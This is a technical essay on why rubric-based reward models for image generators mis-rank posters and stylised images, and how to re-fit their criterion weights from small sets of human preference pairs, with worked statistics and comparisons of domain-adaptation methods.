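The benchmarks may disagree partly because they measure text differently. For TIIF-Bench, Wei and colleagues use software to read the words in the image and match them to the requested words. Each matched pair gets an error between 0 and 1, based on how many letters have to change, and each missing or extra word adds an error of 1. The text score is 1 minus the total error divided by the number of words requested or found, whichever is larger. Suppose a prompt asks for "NIGHT OWLS LIVE FRIDAY" and the poster has "NIGHT OWLZ LIVE". The wrong letter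 in a four-letter word adds 0.25 and the missing word adds 1, so the score is 1 − 1.25/4, or 69%. On UniGenBench++, a poster like this should fail. A generator that goes from badly garbled words to nearly correct ones can therefore gain a lot on TIIF-Bench and nothing on UniGenBench++, while still producing unusable posters.

Something like this seems to have happened with every reward. All six raised the TIIF-Bench text score, by 9.5 to 24.5 points. The HPDv3 list, which has no criterion for correct text, raised it by 19.5 points on both short and long prompts. Rewarding sharp detail and penalising stray lines and melting shapes probably makes letters more legible too. Rewarding the requested words can explain at most a small part of the Pick-a-Pic list's gains of 24.0 and 24.5 points.

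The differences between the two lists may also be due to chance. The full TIIF-Bench has as many text prompts as style prompts, so if the smaller version does too, the text score is an average over about 30 prompts. If the standard deviation across prompts is 30 points, that average has a standard error of 5.5 points, which is larger than either lead. The short-prompt text scores on UniGenBench++ are all consistent with 87 questions and four images per question, or 348 checks. The original generator would then have passed 54 checks, the HPDv3 list 58 and the Pick-a-Pic list 49. HPSv3 did best, with 60. The gap of 11 between the highest and lowest could also be due to chance, and the judge makes mistakes. When Wang and colleagues compared Gemini-2.5-Pro with the majority verdict of five people, it agreed on 87.5% of the text questions and 90% of the style questions.

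Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is also a poor generator for testing a spelling weight. It passes 15.5% of the text questions on short prompts, while the ten strongest generators in the benchmark's detailed analysis average 67.3% across English and Chinese. If it rarely spells a headline correctly, many groups of 24 images contain no correct example to reinforce. Because its lettering is already poor, a harmful weight might do no visible damage here and still ruin the lettering of a stronger generator.

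Overall, people preferred the images from the generator trained with fitted weights. Thirty graduate students each looked at 20 prompts and chose among images from that generator, the original, one trained on a learned score and one trained with equal weights. They chose the fitted-weights image 44.8% of the time, against the 25% expected by chance. Kao and colleagues give a margin of error of about 4 points, which treats all 600 votes as independent. With only 20 prompts, the real margin is probably wider. Kao and colleagues also don't report how many of the prompts involved lettering or a requested style.

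### Garbled text and drift towards photographs

Stronger generators do have lettering and style to lose. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4, two recent generators with downloadable weights. Most of the team work at Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard based on blind votes between images. (Cho-Jui Hsieh is an author of this study as well as those by Kao and Hong and their colleagues, so the three are not fully independent.)

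Ban and colleagues used a reward with three parts. The first is a learned preference score trained on about five million votes. The second is a checklist of what each prompt requests. The third is a checklist of things the image should not add, and it counts only for prompts that call for strict adherence. The researchers put the parts on a common scale and gave each a weight of 1. They didn't fit the weights to choices.

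Trained with the preference score alone, FLUX.2-dev won 50.7% of comparisons with the original, as judged by Gemini-3.5-flash on 1,000 prompts. Its win rate for faithfulness to the prompt was below 50% and kept falling as training went on. Using all three parts together raised the overall win rate to 64.2%. The team then audited 205 prompts on which this version had failed and found two recurring faults. It produced garbled or unrequested text, such as meaningless strings on a napkin when the prompt asked for no words. It also drifted towards photographic images. When a prompt asked for a storybook illustration in the manner of Elsa Beskow, the original generator kept to that style, but the trained one made the picture look photographic.

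One would expect these faults from a reward that gives too little weight to clean lettering and requested styles. But the audit doesn't show how often either fault occurred, and a low weight is only one possible cause. The checklist of requested content has 18 questions for the average prompt, and its score is the share answered yes. A single failed question about style lowers that score by about 0.055, which a small gain in the preference score could outweigh. The checklist doesn't cover garbled words that nobody requested, so giving the whole checklist more weight might reduce the drift towards photographs but wouldn't directly fix the garbled words on the napkin.

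Despite both faults, this version of FLUX.2-dev scored 1,190 in blind votes on the public leaderboard, against 1,133 for the original. A model's overall preference score can therefore rise while its lettering and style get worse on some prompts.

Ideogram 4 was already strong at lettering, but Ban and colleagues found that further training could "substantially degrade" its text rendering, so they added a text-recognition reward to all the runs they report. They give no figures for the degradation without it. Even with that addition, the model trained on the preference score won only 26.6% of comparisons with the original Ideogram 4, while the model trained on the full reward won 55.3%. On FLUX.2-dev, training on the preference score alone roughly broke even. The difference may have to do with lettering, but the two generators differ in many other ways, and each result comes from a single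 training run.

The choice of training prompts could have contributed to both faults. Ban and colleagues used Gemini-3.5-flash to filter real user requests down to 10,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts. Its last instruction was to check that each prompt was mainly a visual description "rather than a slide/marketing/logo/text-overlay request". Some such requests passed, since one of the published test examples asks for a round logo for a YouTube channel, but the filter must have made them rarer. Their rarity would weaken any correction from the reward when the generator's lettering got worse, and make the damage harder to see in the test results.

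Training on 100,000 unfiltered prompts gave a win rate 3.6 percentage points lower than training on filtered prompts, which Ban and colleagues attribute to poor prompts. They don't report the effect on lettering. If they tested on their standard set of filtered prompts, that would also have favoured the model trained on filtered prompts. For a poster generator, the training prompts matter as much as the weights, because even weights fitted on posters would have little effect if hardly any of the prompts were for posters.

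## When is the problem something other than the weights?

Re-fitting changes only the numbers that multiply the judge's scores, so it helps only if those scores contain the information that decides people's choices. They may lack it because no criterion covers lettering, the judge misreads the letters, or the wording of a criterion already puts looks ahead of spelling. People may also judge posters in a way that no weighted sum of separate scores can reproduce. Each of these faults can look like a bad set of weights, because each can cause a lavish poster with a misspelled name to rank above a plain one that is correct.

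### Missing criteria

VisionReward's image list has no question about lettering, so a misspelling affects the reward mainly through the prompt-match score. Suppose two posters differ by a single wrong letter, and the correctly spelled one scores 0.02 higher on prompt match. With the published weight of 2.354, the model predicts that 51% of people will choose the correct poster. Raising that to 90% would take a weight of about 110. At that weight, a 0.1 difference in prompt match caused by something else, such as a missing tree, would change the reward by 11 and outweigh everything else on the list. A re-fit on posters would more likely rely on a question whose answers correlate with bad lettering, such as whether the image looks fragmented, which works only as long as the two faults occur together.

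AutoRubric-T2I can write new criteria, but its instructions do little to steer it towards lettering. Kao and colleagues tell Gemini-3-Flash to explain each choice only by visual quality and agreement with the prompt. They list five aspects of each, including clarity, richness of detail and faithfulness to the requested style, but none of the ten is lettering or layout. A misspelled headline can still count as a wrong attribute, and three of the four published lists of criteria include one on correct or clean text, but font choice and spacing do not clearly fit any of the ten aspects.

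The later rounds search for missing criteria only among the source pairs, so they can find little about lettering if few of those pairs involve it. Rerunning the search on poster pairs would fix this better than re-fitting the weights, and it takes hours rather than days.

A spelling criterion alone would not cover posters. Lai and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on several rewards and examined the resulting posters. HPSv3 and UnifiedReward improved the main headlines but added a lot of illegible small print, like the credits at the foot of a film poster, which can appear even when every requested word is correct. Using PaddleOCR, a text-recognition program, as the reward made the characters more accurate but the fonts less attractive and less well integrated with the picture. A list of criteria for posters therefore needs separate entries for unrequested text and typographic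 craft.

One way to check whether the criteria cover typographic faults is to add one fault at a time to good posters with an image editor. If removing a letter from the headline changes no score, reading the list of criteria shows whether it lacks a suitable one or the judge failed to apply it.

### Judge errors

*GlyphPrinter* (Shuai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge error that affects training methods which use text recognition to reward correct lettering. Two recognition models, PP-OCR and Qwen2-VL, returned the same text for images with correct glyphs (the drawn shapes of characters) and images with faulty ones. A reward based on their output would therefore treat the faulty glyphs as correct. This weakness is natural, since a good text reader is supposed to recognise a badly drawn letter.

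Shuai and colleagues show this by example and give no error rate, but their test results contain some indirect evidence. To compare several generators, they had a vision-language model read the text in the images, and 20 volunteers compared the glyphs with correctly drawn ones and rated their accuracy from 1 to 10. On complex Chinese characters, 66% of texts from the generator EasyText were fully correct by the model's reading, against 37% for Qwen-Image. EasyText also led in six of the seven languages in the other test set. Yet the volunteers rated Qwen-Image higher for glyph accuracy (7.97 against 7.44). Missing or extra strokes that the model overlooked could explain the reversal. But the volunteers also found Qwen-Image's pictures more attractive (8.07 against 7.10), which may have influenced their glyph ratings.

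AutoRubric-T2I's judge answers yes-or-no questions instead of transcribing the text, and Kao and colleagues don't report how accurate its answers are on lettering. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *PromptEcho* that when a vision-language model scores an image directly, the results are subject to sampling randomness and hallucinations, meaning reports of things that aren't there. Randomness shouldn't affect AutoRubric-T2I, which uses the probability of "yes" instead of sampling an answer. Hallucination could, because the judge is given the prompt and might report the requested headline even if the image shows something different.

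How the model is asked to judge an image also matters. Liu and colleagues show the model an image and measure the probability it assigns to the original prompt as a description. They report that this works better as a training reward than asking the same model for a score. Their main tests measure how well images match long descriptions, so the result may not hold for detecting a single wrong letter.

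A model from the same family as AutoRubric-T2I's judges also seems to have trouble telling good posters apart. Lai and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL-Plus 1,223 pairs of posters, each in both orders. It agreed with people 98.7% of the time when the preferred poster came first and 14.2% of the time when it came second, so it must have picked whichever poster came first in both orders for at least 84% of the pairs. AutoRubric-T2I avoids this bias by scoring images one at a time, but its judges may still have trouble telling good posters apart.

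A larger weight can't make up for a judge that misses most errors. Suppose the judge passes 90% of correctly spelled posters and 80% of misspelled ones, and that its mistakes are independent. When one of each is compared, the spelling score favours the correct poster in 18% of pairs, favours the misspelled one in 8%, and ties in the other 74%. If nothing else separates the posters and ties are broken at random, the model ranks 55% of such pairs correctly at any positive weight.

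People should check the judge by answering the same questions about the same posters. The judge's accuracy should be calculated separately for correct and faulty posters, since a judge that always outputs "yes" is 90% accurate if 90% of the posters are correct.

### Trade-offs inside the wording

Two criteria in the 8B list from HPDv3 rank accurate text below atmosphere or setting. Kao and colleagues prompt Gemini-3-Flash to describe any trade-offs behind a person's choice, which encourages such rules. At least six of the list's 19 criteria rank one merit or fault against another, and together they have 27% of the total weight.

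Re-fitting on posters could set the weights of the two lettering criteria to zero, but it couldn't make them favour correct text. Under one of these criteria, atmosphere matters more than accurate text when the image looks much better. A judge might give 0.9 to any lavish poster and 0.2 to any plain one, regardless of spelling. A negative weight would then favour plain posters, including misspelled ones. Two plain posters would get the same score, so no weight on this criterion could reward the one with correct spelling. If both weights were zero, the problem would instead be that no criterion rewards correct text.

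Stylised images have a similar problem. Two criteria in the same list, with weights of 1.05 and 0.16, treat pixelation as a fault, but a user who asks for pixel art wants visible pixels. The judge can read the prompt and may make allowances, though the criteria include no instruction to do so. Re-fitting on pixel art could lower the larger weight, but that would also reduce the same criterion's penalty for blur, which is still a fault in pixel art.

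Kao and colleagues describe the criteria as "broadly applicable", which is true of a rule such as "the requested text is spelled correctly" but not of rules that rank one quality above another. Those rules are easy to find because most contain a phrase like "over", "in favor of" or "more significant than". The fix is to split each one into separate criteria, such as one for atmosphere and one for accurate text, so that the regression can estimate the trade-off from posters.

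### Preferences that don't add up

One misspelled title may ruin a poster however good the rest is. A weighted sum can reproduce this effect if the weight on spelling is large enough. In the 32B list from Pick-a-Pic, the other 19 weights add up to 13.9, so correct text would need a weight above 13.9, instead of 0.41, to guarantee that it outweighs them all. But then a difference of 0.05 in the judge's scores for two correctly spelled titles would contribute 0.70, more than the maximum contribution of each of ten other criteria.

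Other patterns can't be reproduced with any weights. For example, a concert poster might be useless if either the title or the date is wrong, and people choosing between two useless posters might pick the one with the better picture.

| Pair | First poster | Second poster | Differences in title, date and artwork | People choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Title right, date right, plain | Title wrong, date right, rich | +1, 0, −1 | First |
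| 2 | Title right, date wrong, plain | Title wrong, date wrong, rich | +1, 0, −1 | Second |

The score differences are identical, so a weighted sum must make the same prediction for both pairs. The first choice requires the title to have more weight than the artwork, and the second requires the opposite. If people choose as shown 90% of the time and the first kind of pair is four times as common, the best weighted sum is right 74% of the time, while a rule that checked the date first would be right 90% of the time.

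Adding the criterion "All the requested words and numbers are correct" solves this case, because it separates the posters in the first pair but not in the second. With a weight of 3 on this criterion, 1 on artwork and 0 on the title alone, the sum ranks both pairs correctly. Whether preferences are additive therefore depends partly on which criteria are on the list. A gate, like VisionReward's question about whether there are any hands, is another way to make one answer depend on another.

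Statisticians call this kind of dependence an interaction. A test for one compares how often the richer poster wins when both posters are spelled correctly with how often it wins when both are misspelled. A weighted sum predicts the same rate in both cases if the other score differences are the same. If the actual rates were 90% and 50%, about 40 pairs of each kind would be enough to show the difference.

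### PosterReward

Lai and colleagues argue that posters have this problem in general. They divide poster quality into basic visual quality, AI artefacts, textual accuracy, fidelity to the prompt, and aesthetic value. They write that these dimensions "cannot be reduced to a simple weighted average". Their alternative, PosterReward, is a neural network that takes a written analysis of all five as input and returns one score.

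They trained it mainly on pairs labelled by other models. Image generators produced about 1.8 million posters, and several rounds of filtering selected candidate pairs. Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5 and GLM-4.5V then compared each pair twice, with the order swapped. The team kept a pair if at least five of the six verdicts agreed, which left 70,000 pairs. Four experts checked a sample of 1,000. At least three of them agreed with the label in 78.6% of cases and disagreed with it in 10.7%. The experts were more divided on the rest.

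Training had four stages, starting from Qwen3-VL-8B, the usual judge in AutoRubric-T2I:

1. The model learned from 246,000 analyses of single images and 160,000 comparisons of pairs, all written by Gemini-2.5-Pro.
2. It wrote three answers to each task, another model picked the best, and it trained on those.
3. A separate scoring network learned to turn the image, the prompt and the analysis into a number, using the Bradley–Terry loss on the 70,000 poster pairs and 100,000 pairs from HPDv3.
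4. Reinforcement learning adjusted the analyses so that preferred images scored higher and rejected ones lower.

The team built PosterRewardBench for testing, using 1,740 pairs on which at least three of four professional annotators agreed. The Basic part has 517 pairs from older generators such as Flux. The Advanced part has 1,223 pairs from newer generators, which are better and closer to one another in quality. The table also includes a simpler version of the scorer that omits the written analysis and was trained on different data.

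| Reward model | Training pairs | HPDv3 | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | General | 76.9% | 72.9% | 41.2% |
| Simpler scorer | 100,000 general | 75.8% | 57.0% | 34.1% |
| Simpler scorer | 70,000 poster | 63.9% | 83.0% | 84.6% |
| Simpler scorer | Both | 77.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| PosterReward | Both | 77.8% | 86.7% | 86.0% |

ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and UnifiedReward score between 44% and 53% on the Advanced part. GPT-5, comparing two posters directly, gets 85.4% on Basic and 82.9% on Advanced.

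Models trained on general preference data score well below 50% on the Advanced part. If they had learned nothing useful about posters, they should score close to 50%, so something they learned to score highly must be more common in the posters people rejected. About 40% of the Advanced pairs have Chinese prompts, which Lai and colleagues think existing reward models can't evaluate. But guessing on those pairs wouldn't fully explain HPSv3's result, because it would still have to be right on only 35% of the English ones. These results are the clearest evidence so far that general preferences can mislead on posters, although they concern single learned scores, not fitted weights.

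Adding poster pairs to the general training pairs raises the simpler scorer's accuracy on the Advanced part by 50.9 points. Adding the written analysis and reinforcement learning raises it by only another 1.0 point there and 2.8 points on Basic, which could be partly chance. The results therefore show that a model trained on posters does much better on posters. They don't show that weighting fails, because none of the published comparisons includes a weighted sum of the five dimensions, so it is unknown how well one fitted to the same pairs would do.

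A direct test of the weighted sum would have one judge score every poster on the five dimensions. One model would fit five weights to the 70,000 pairs. A second would also fit weights to the ten products of two dimensions, so that the value of one dimension could depend on another. If the second model were no better on PosterRewardBench, there would be little reason to give up the weighted sum. The benchmark is large enough that, if the two models disagreed on a tenth of its pairs, a two-point difference in accuracy would be unlikely to arise by chance.

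### What to check before re-fitting

The coverage of the criteria is the first thing to check, because reading the list takes almost no effort. The list should include criteria for correct text, unrequested text, typographic craft and the requested style, and no criterion should already contain a trade-off.

The next step is to collect people's choices between a few hundred pairs of posters, and have both people and the judge answer the criteria questions for each poster. If a weighted sum fitted to the human answers predicts held-out choices well, but one fitted to the judge's answers doesn't, the judge needs replacing or its questions need rewording. If even the human answers predict poorly, adding a few products of criteria, such as correct text times artwork, is worth trying. A clear improvement in prediction suggests that the criteria interact. If there is no clear improvement, the list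 is probably missing something, and the annotators can say what decided their choices.

If the judge's answers are accurate and a plain sum is adequate, the source weights are probably the cause, and re-fitting them is the repair to try.

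## How can weights be re-fitted on a small in-domain sample?

Re-fitting keeps the criteria and the judge as they are and estimates only the weights again, from people's choices between posters or stylised images. Kao and colleagues call this the natural remedy for weights that don't suit a new kind of prompt, since 256 preference pairs were enough for their original fit. They don't spell out a procedure, but one follows from how they fitted the original weights:

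1. Collect prompts of the target kind, make several images for each, and ask people to choose between pairs of them.
2. Set some of the prompts aside for testing, along with all their pairs.
3. Have the judge score every image on every criterion, and subtract to get the score differences.
4. Run the logistic regression on the remaining pairs, without a constant term.
5. Compare the old and new weights on the pairs set aside.

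Re-fitting the weights takes little computing time. In the full search for criteria, the judge answered about 180,000 questions on the source pairs in 1.5 to 3 hours. Writing the rules and checking the lists on validation pairs each took another 15 to 30 minutes. A re-fit needs no new rules and only one round of scoring. With 20 criteria, 256 pairs require 256 × 2 × 20 = 10,240 answers, which would take 5 to 10 minutes at the same speed. Collecting human judgments takes longer. If three people judge each pair and each choice takes 30 seconds, 500 pairs require 12.5 hours of work.

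After each round, AutoRubric-T2I deletes criteria with zero weight, so re-fitting the final list can't bring back a spelling rule that the program dropped because too few source pairs differed on it. Keeping every candidate criterion from the search and scoring the posters on all of them before re-fitting is safer, even if that doubles or triples the amount of judging.

### Five ways to set the new weights

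The methods below differ in how much they rely on the source data. In the table, v is a source weight, w is a new weight, and "loss" is the logistic loss summed over the pairs.

| Method | What the fit minimises | What it needs from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh fit | Loss on in-domain pairs | Nothing |
| Pull towards the source weights | Loss on in-domain pairs + (λ/2) × ((w₁ − v₁)² + … + (wₙ − vₙ)²) | The weights |
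| Pooling | Loss on source pairs + κ × loss on in-domain pairs | The pairs and their scores |
| Group multipliers | Loss on in-domain pairs, where w = m × v and each group of criteria has its own m | The weights |
| Equal weights | Nothing, since every weight is 1 | Nothing |

Fitting twenty weights from scratch to a couple of hundred pairs is possible but unstable. Suppose that in twelve pairs the posters differ only in spelling, and people choose the correctly spelled one 85% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of 1.73. There is a 14% chance that they choose it in all twelve pairs. The loss then keeps falling as the weight grows, so no finite weight minimises it. The L1 penalty in AutoRubric-T2I would stop the weight at ln 11, or 2.40.

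**Pulling towards the source weights.** A penalty normally pulls weights towards zero, but it can just as well pull them towards the source weights. Daumé (2009), in *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, credits this idea to Chelba and Acero, who used it in 2004 for maximum-entropy classifiers, a family that includes logistic regression. The new weight then stays close to the old one unless the new data give enough reason to move it. For a single weight, with the others held still, the result is roughly

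new weight = (λ × source weight + n × I × in-domain estimate) / (λ + n × I)

Here n is the number of informative pairs, those that differ on the criterion, and I is the information in each. Information measures how sharply the loss rises as the weight moves away from its best value. For one pair it equals p(1 − p)d², where p is the predicted probability and d is the score difference. If the score difference is 1, the maximum, and the predicted probability is 72%, the information is 0.2.

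Suppose spelling has a source weight of 0.2, fitting on the posters alone would give 1.4, and λ is 10. At 0.2 per pair, 50 informative pairs carry as much information as the penalty (50 × 0.2 = 10), so the new weight is halfway between the two values, at 0.8. With 200 informative pairs, it is (2 + 56) / 50, or 1.16. In the concert-poster example, the spelling weight had to exceed 1.19 to rank the correct poster first with the other two weights unchanged, so even 200 pairs would leave the misspelled poster just ahead.

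The penalty is too strong in this case. Setting λ to 10 assumes that weights shift by about 1/√10, or 0.32, but this one shifts by 1.2. With λ at 1, fifty informative pairs would give an estimate of 1.29. But with the same number of pairs and λ at 10, the penalised estimate is on average more accurate than a fresh fit only if the true weight lies within about 0.55 of the source weight. Because the shift is unknown in advance, people usually choose λ by cross-validation. The procedure divides the in-domain pairs into, say, five parts, fits the weights on four of them with several values of λ, and measures the loss on the fifth. It repeats this with each part left out in turn and keeps the λ with the lowest average loss.

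The pull can also use absolute distance instead of squared distance, in which case most weights stay exactly where they were. In the same example, with an absolute penalty of λ = 1, four informative pairs would leave the spelling weight at 0.2 and fifty would move it to 1.3. Tian and Feng (2021), in *Transfer Learning under High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, first fit one set of weights to the source and target data together, then use such a penalty to fit a correction to those weights on the target data alone. If posters differ from other images on a few criteria, this should give a short list of corrections that a person can read and question.

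A single λ treats all source weights as equally reliable, but a general dataset may contain many pairs that differ in lighting and hardly any that differ in spelling. Pooling, which fits the weights to the source and poster pairs together, accounts for this automatically. Suppose six source pairs differ in spelling and give it a weight of 0.2, while fifty poster pairs give it 1.4. If each pair has an information of 0.2, the pooled weight is (1.2 × 0.2 + 10 × 1.4) / 11.2, or 1.27, which is close to the poster weight because so few source pairs differ in spelling. Now suppose 150 source pairs differ in lighting and give it a weight of 1.5, while fifty poster pairs give it 0.5. The pooled weight is 1.25, still close to the source. Counting each poster pair three times (κ = 3) lowers it to 1.0. Cross-validation can also set κ. However, pooling requires the source pairs and the judge's scores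 for them, so a published table of weights is not enough.

**Group multipliers.** With very few pairs, it may be better to estimate three or four numbers than twenty. The criteria fall into groups, such as lettering, style and general looks, and each group gets one multiplier for all its source weights. In the concert-poster example, lighting and the main subject put Poster A ahead by 0.83, and spelling puts Poster B ahead by 0.28. Poster B ranks first once the lettering multiplier exceeds 2.96. The fit is still a logistic regression, but its inputs are the group subtotals. Xu and colleagues already calculate such subtotals for VisionReward's dimensions and use them to choose training pairs where one image is at least as good as the other on every dimension.

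Multipliers preserve the ratios between weights within a group, including any errors in them, and leave weights of zero unchanged, such as those on VisionReward's questions about realistic detail. A lettering multiplier also wouldn't improve the 8B list from HPDv3, which doesn't reward correct text.

**Equal weights** need no preference pairs, so they make a good baseline. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes found that equally weighted sums of predictors forecast outcomes such as students' grades better than experts' intuition did. Collins, in *Model complexity*, attributes much of this success to the trade-off between bias and variance. Equal weights are biased, but they don't vary with the quirks of a small sample as fitted weights do.

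On the three criteria in the concert-poster example, equal weights put the correct poster ahead by 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.1. In the 32B list from Pick-a-Pic, they would raise the correct-text criterion's share of the weight from 2.8% to 5%. But equal weights give more influence to qualities that more criteria cover, so it would make more sense to group the criteria by quality and give each group an equal share. Fitted positive weights beat equal weights by only one or two points on general images, and a re-fit that can't beat equal weights on posters isn't worth doing.

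### Evidence on which method works

Nobody has published a comparison of these methods on image criteria. Daumé compared most of them on text, in tasks such as finding names or labelling each word's part of speech. Each task had a source domain with plenty of labelled data and a target domain that usually had less. In one task, a program labelled words in medical abstracts after training mainly on text from the Wall Street Journal.

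| Fit | Errors on medical abstracts |
|---|---|
| Source data only | 12.02% |
| Source and target pooled equally | 5.43% |
| Target data only | 4.15% |
| Pooled, with less weight on the source | 4.15% |
| Pull towards the source weights | 3.99% |

Simply pooling the source and target data gave worse results than training on the target data alone, because the 950,028 source examples overwhelmed the 11,264 target examples. The same would happen to 200 poster pairs pooled with VisionReward's 44,000 general pairs.

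Daumé reports twenty such comparisons. In ten of them, the target-only fit made fewer errors than the source-only fit, and the pull beat weighted pooling in nine of those ten. In another nine, the source-only fit made fewer errors, and weighted pooling beat the pull every time. The target-only and source-only fits tied in the remaining comparison. It is therefore worth running these two fits first. If a fresh fit on posters predicts held-out choices better than the source weights do, a pull is the more promising next step, and if it predicts them worse, weighted pooling is.

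These results are only a rough guide for image rewards. Eight of the nine cases in the second group are sections of the same collection of texts, so they are not independent. The programs also had tens or hundreds of thousands of weights to estimate, which makes information from the source more valuable than it would be with twenty weights.

Daumé's own method fits both domains at once. *Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks by Parameter Augmentation* (2016) describes each domain's weight as the sum of a shared part and a domain-specific part, with a penalty that keeps all the parts small. The method had the lowest or nearly the lowest error rate everywhere except in those eight sections. But it turns twenty weights into sixty, and *Domain adaptation in small-scale and heterogeneous biological datasets* (2024) advises caution with it when datasets are small. Daumé also shows that its penalty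 works much like a pull towards the source weights, so the simpler method is probably almost as good for a small poster sample.

A related joint fit of v and w uses an absolute penalty instead of a squared one. For one source, the penalty on each criterion is λ(|w| + a|v − w|) (*Post-Transfer Learning Statistical Inference in High-Dimensional Regression*, 2025). *TransFusion* (2024) introduced this fit for linear regression and recommends using it alone when the target sample is very small. For larger samples, it adds a correction fitted only to the target data, as Tian and Feng do.

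Adding source data can also make the result worse than using none, which statisticians call negative transfer. Tian and Feng give a simple check for this. With 240 poster pairs, it would divide them into three groups of 80. For each group, it would fit one set of weights to the source pairs plus the other 160 poster pairs, and another to those 160 alone, then calculate the loss of both on the 80 left out. The source pairs are used only if the average loss with them is lower than, equal to or only slightly higher than the average loss without them. The allowed margin depends on how much the loss of the posters-only fit varies between the three groups.

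### How many pairs a re-fit needs

Xu and colleagues measured how VisionReward's accuracy on pairs from HPDv2 grows with the number of pairs used to fit its weights.

| Pairs used for fitting | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.6% | 80.3% | 80.6% | 80.9% | 81.3% | 81.3% |

Most of the gain from fitting comes from the first 200 pairs. VisionReward's prompt-match score, VQAScore, gets 69.7% on these test pairs by itself. Fitting on 200 pairs raises this to 77.6%, and fitting on 8,000 raises it to 81.3%. This looks encouraging for a small poster sample, especially as VisionReward has about 60 weights to fit and AutoRubric-T2I has about 20.

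Posters may need more pairs than the curve suggests. HPDv2 compares images from generators of very different quality, so within a pair, many questions probably favour the same image. Quite different sets of weights would then rank that image first, and accuracy can be high even if the weights are inaccurate. In 200 general pairs, a large share will differ on common qualities such as clarity, while 200 poster pairs might include only 40 that differ in spelling. However, a re-fit may need fewer pairs than these fits did, because it can start from the source weights and they all started from scratch.

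In a robotics experiment, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023, *Promptable Behaviors*) estimated how much people cared about five objectives of a household robot, such as speed, safety and exploring the house. People compared pairs of routes, and the researchers fitted weights to their choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. They then compared these with weights set by experts, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions. The similarity was 0.36 with 20 or 50 pairs and 0.90 with 500.

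Five equal weights would have a cosine similarity of at least 0.45 with any set of non-negative weights, so the fits on 20 and 50 pairs were worse than no fit. They also seem to have put nearly all the weight on one objective, since their concentration of 0.8 is the highest value the Gini index can reach with five numbers. Regularising towards equal weights or the source weights should prevent such extremes. The researchers also required the weights to add up to 1, which ordinary logistic regression doesn't, so the result may exaggerate the problem with small samples.

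Results were better when people saw two groups of two routes, each group produced with its own set of weights, and chose the group they liked more. After 25 such choices, the cosine similarity was 0.94. For posters, each group could contain the images that one candidate set of weights ranks first for several prompts.

The information formula gives a rough sample size for ordinary pairs. The standard error of a weight in a fresh fit is at least 1/√(n × I), so an error of 0.3 on spelling requires about 56 informative pairs with an information of 0.2 each. If a quarter of the poster pairs differ that clearly in spelling, the fit needs about 220 pairs, and more if spelling correlates with other qualities. Kao and colleagues' figure of 256 is therefore reasonable for posters if enough of the pairs differ on the relevant criteria.

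### Choosing informative pairs

How often a random pair differs in spelling depends mostly on the generator. If it spells the title correctly 30% of the time, 42% of random pairs contain one correct and one incorrect title, so about 120 pairs yield 50 informative ones. If it spells the title correctly 2% of the time, getting 50 informative pairs takes nearly 1,300 random pairs, and a generator that always spells it correctly yields none.

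Choosing pairs by the judge's scores takes much less work. For example, eight images for one prompt form 28 possible pairs, and once the judge has scored the images, a program can pick the pairs whose lettering scores differ most. These pairs are more useful because the information a pair provides grows with the square of the difference, so a pair that differs by 0.5 provides a quarter as much information as a pair that differs by 1.

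The best pairs also involve a conflict, such as a plain image with correct text against a lavish one with misspelled text. When the current weights give a pair even odds, its information is 0.25 times the squared difference in scores. At odds of 95 to 5, it is about a fifth of that, because people's choice is rarely a surprise. Choosing pairs by their scores does not bias the weights if the weighted sum describes people's choices well, because the selection doesn't depend on which image people chose.

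AutoRubric-T2I's selection would be a poor choice here because it relies on an existing reward model, and such models often misjudge posters. A re-fit should use the judge's scores on the criteria instead.

Keeping only the pairs on which annotators agree inflates the fitted weights. Suppose 70% of people prefer the correctly spelled poster when the two differ in nothing else, which corresponds to a weight of 0.85. If five people judge each pair and the researchers keep only unanimous verdicts, the correct poster wins 98.6% of the remaining pairs, and the fitted weight is 4.24, exactly five times as large. Other weights grow by the same factor if the annotators judge independently and by the same rule, so the rankings stay the same. But pulling the new weights towards the source weights, or pooling, would then combine weights on two different scales. A sensible precaution is to fit one overall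 multiplier for the source weights first and pull towards the rescaled values. It is also better to keep split verdicts, counting a three-to-two vote as three choices for one poster and two for the other.

### What the positive-only constraint permits

If weights can't be negative, a re-fit can lower a weight only to zero. This hardly matters for spelling, but it can matter for stylised images. In the earlier example, people chose the more realistically detailed image in only 30% of stylised pairs, so the pooled source weight of 0.51 would predict their choice correctly in 30% of these pairs. A weight of zero would leave the prediction to chance and be correct half the time, while a negative weight would be correct 70% of the time.

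A new criterion, such as "the level of detail suits the requested style", can account for the difference without a negative weight. The judge then has to score every image on it, which takes minutes. Alternatively, the re-fit can allow negative weights. If it penalises distance from the source weights, which are all positive, a weight would become negative only if the stylised pairs gave strong evidence for it. Even then, the weight should stay negative in a second sample before anyone relies on it, because VisionReward's negative weights came from overlapping questions.

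If weights must be non-negative, that constraint should apply during the fit. Suppose two sharpness criteria nearly always rise and fall together, and an unconstrained fit gives them weights of 2.0 and −1.2, for a combined effect of 0.8. AutoRubric-T2I's method of deleting the negative weight afterwards would leave 2.0, making sharpness count two and a half times as much as the data support. A fit constrained from the start would give a combined weight near 0.8.

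### Testing the new weights

The test pairs should be a random sample of the images and prompts on which people will use the reward model, even if the fitting pairs were chosen differently. A test made up of pairs chosen because the better-spelled image looks worse would exaggerate the benefit of a larger spelling weight.

The fitting and test pairs also have to come from different prompts. If a prompt for a jazz poster has pairs in both sets, the same image can appear in both, and weights that happen to suit it will look better than they are. For the same reason, prompts built from one template, with only the band's name changed, should all go in the same set. λ and the method should also be chosen using only the fitting pairs, because if ten versions are compared on the test pairs, the best score will be partly luck.

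Several pairs from one prompt are less informative than the same number from different prompts. With four pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between the model's successes on pairs from the same prompt, 200 test pairs are only about as informative as 105 independent ones.

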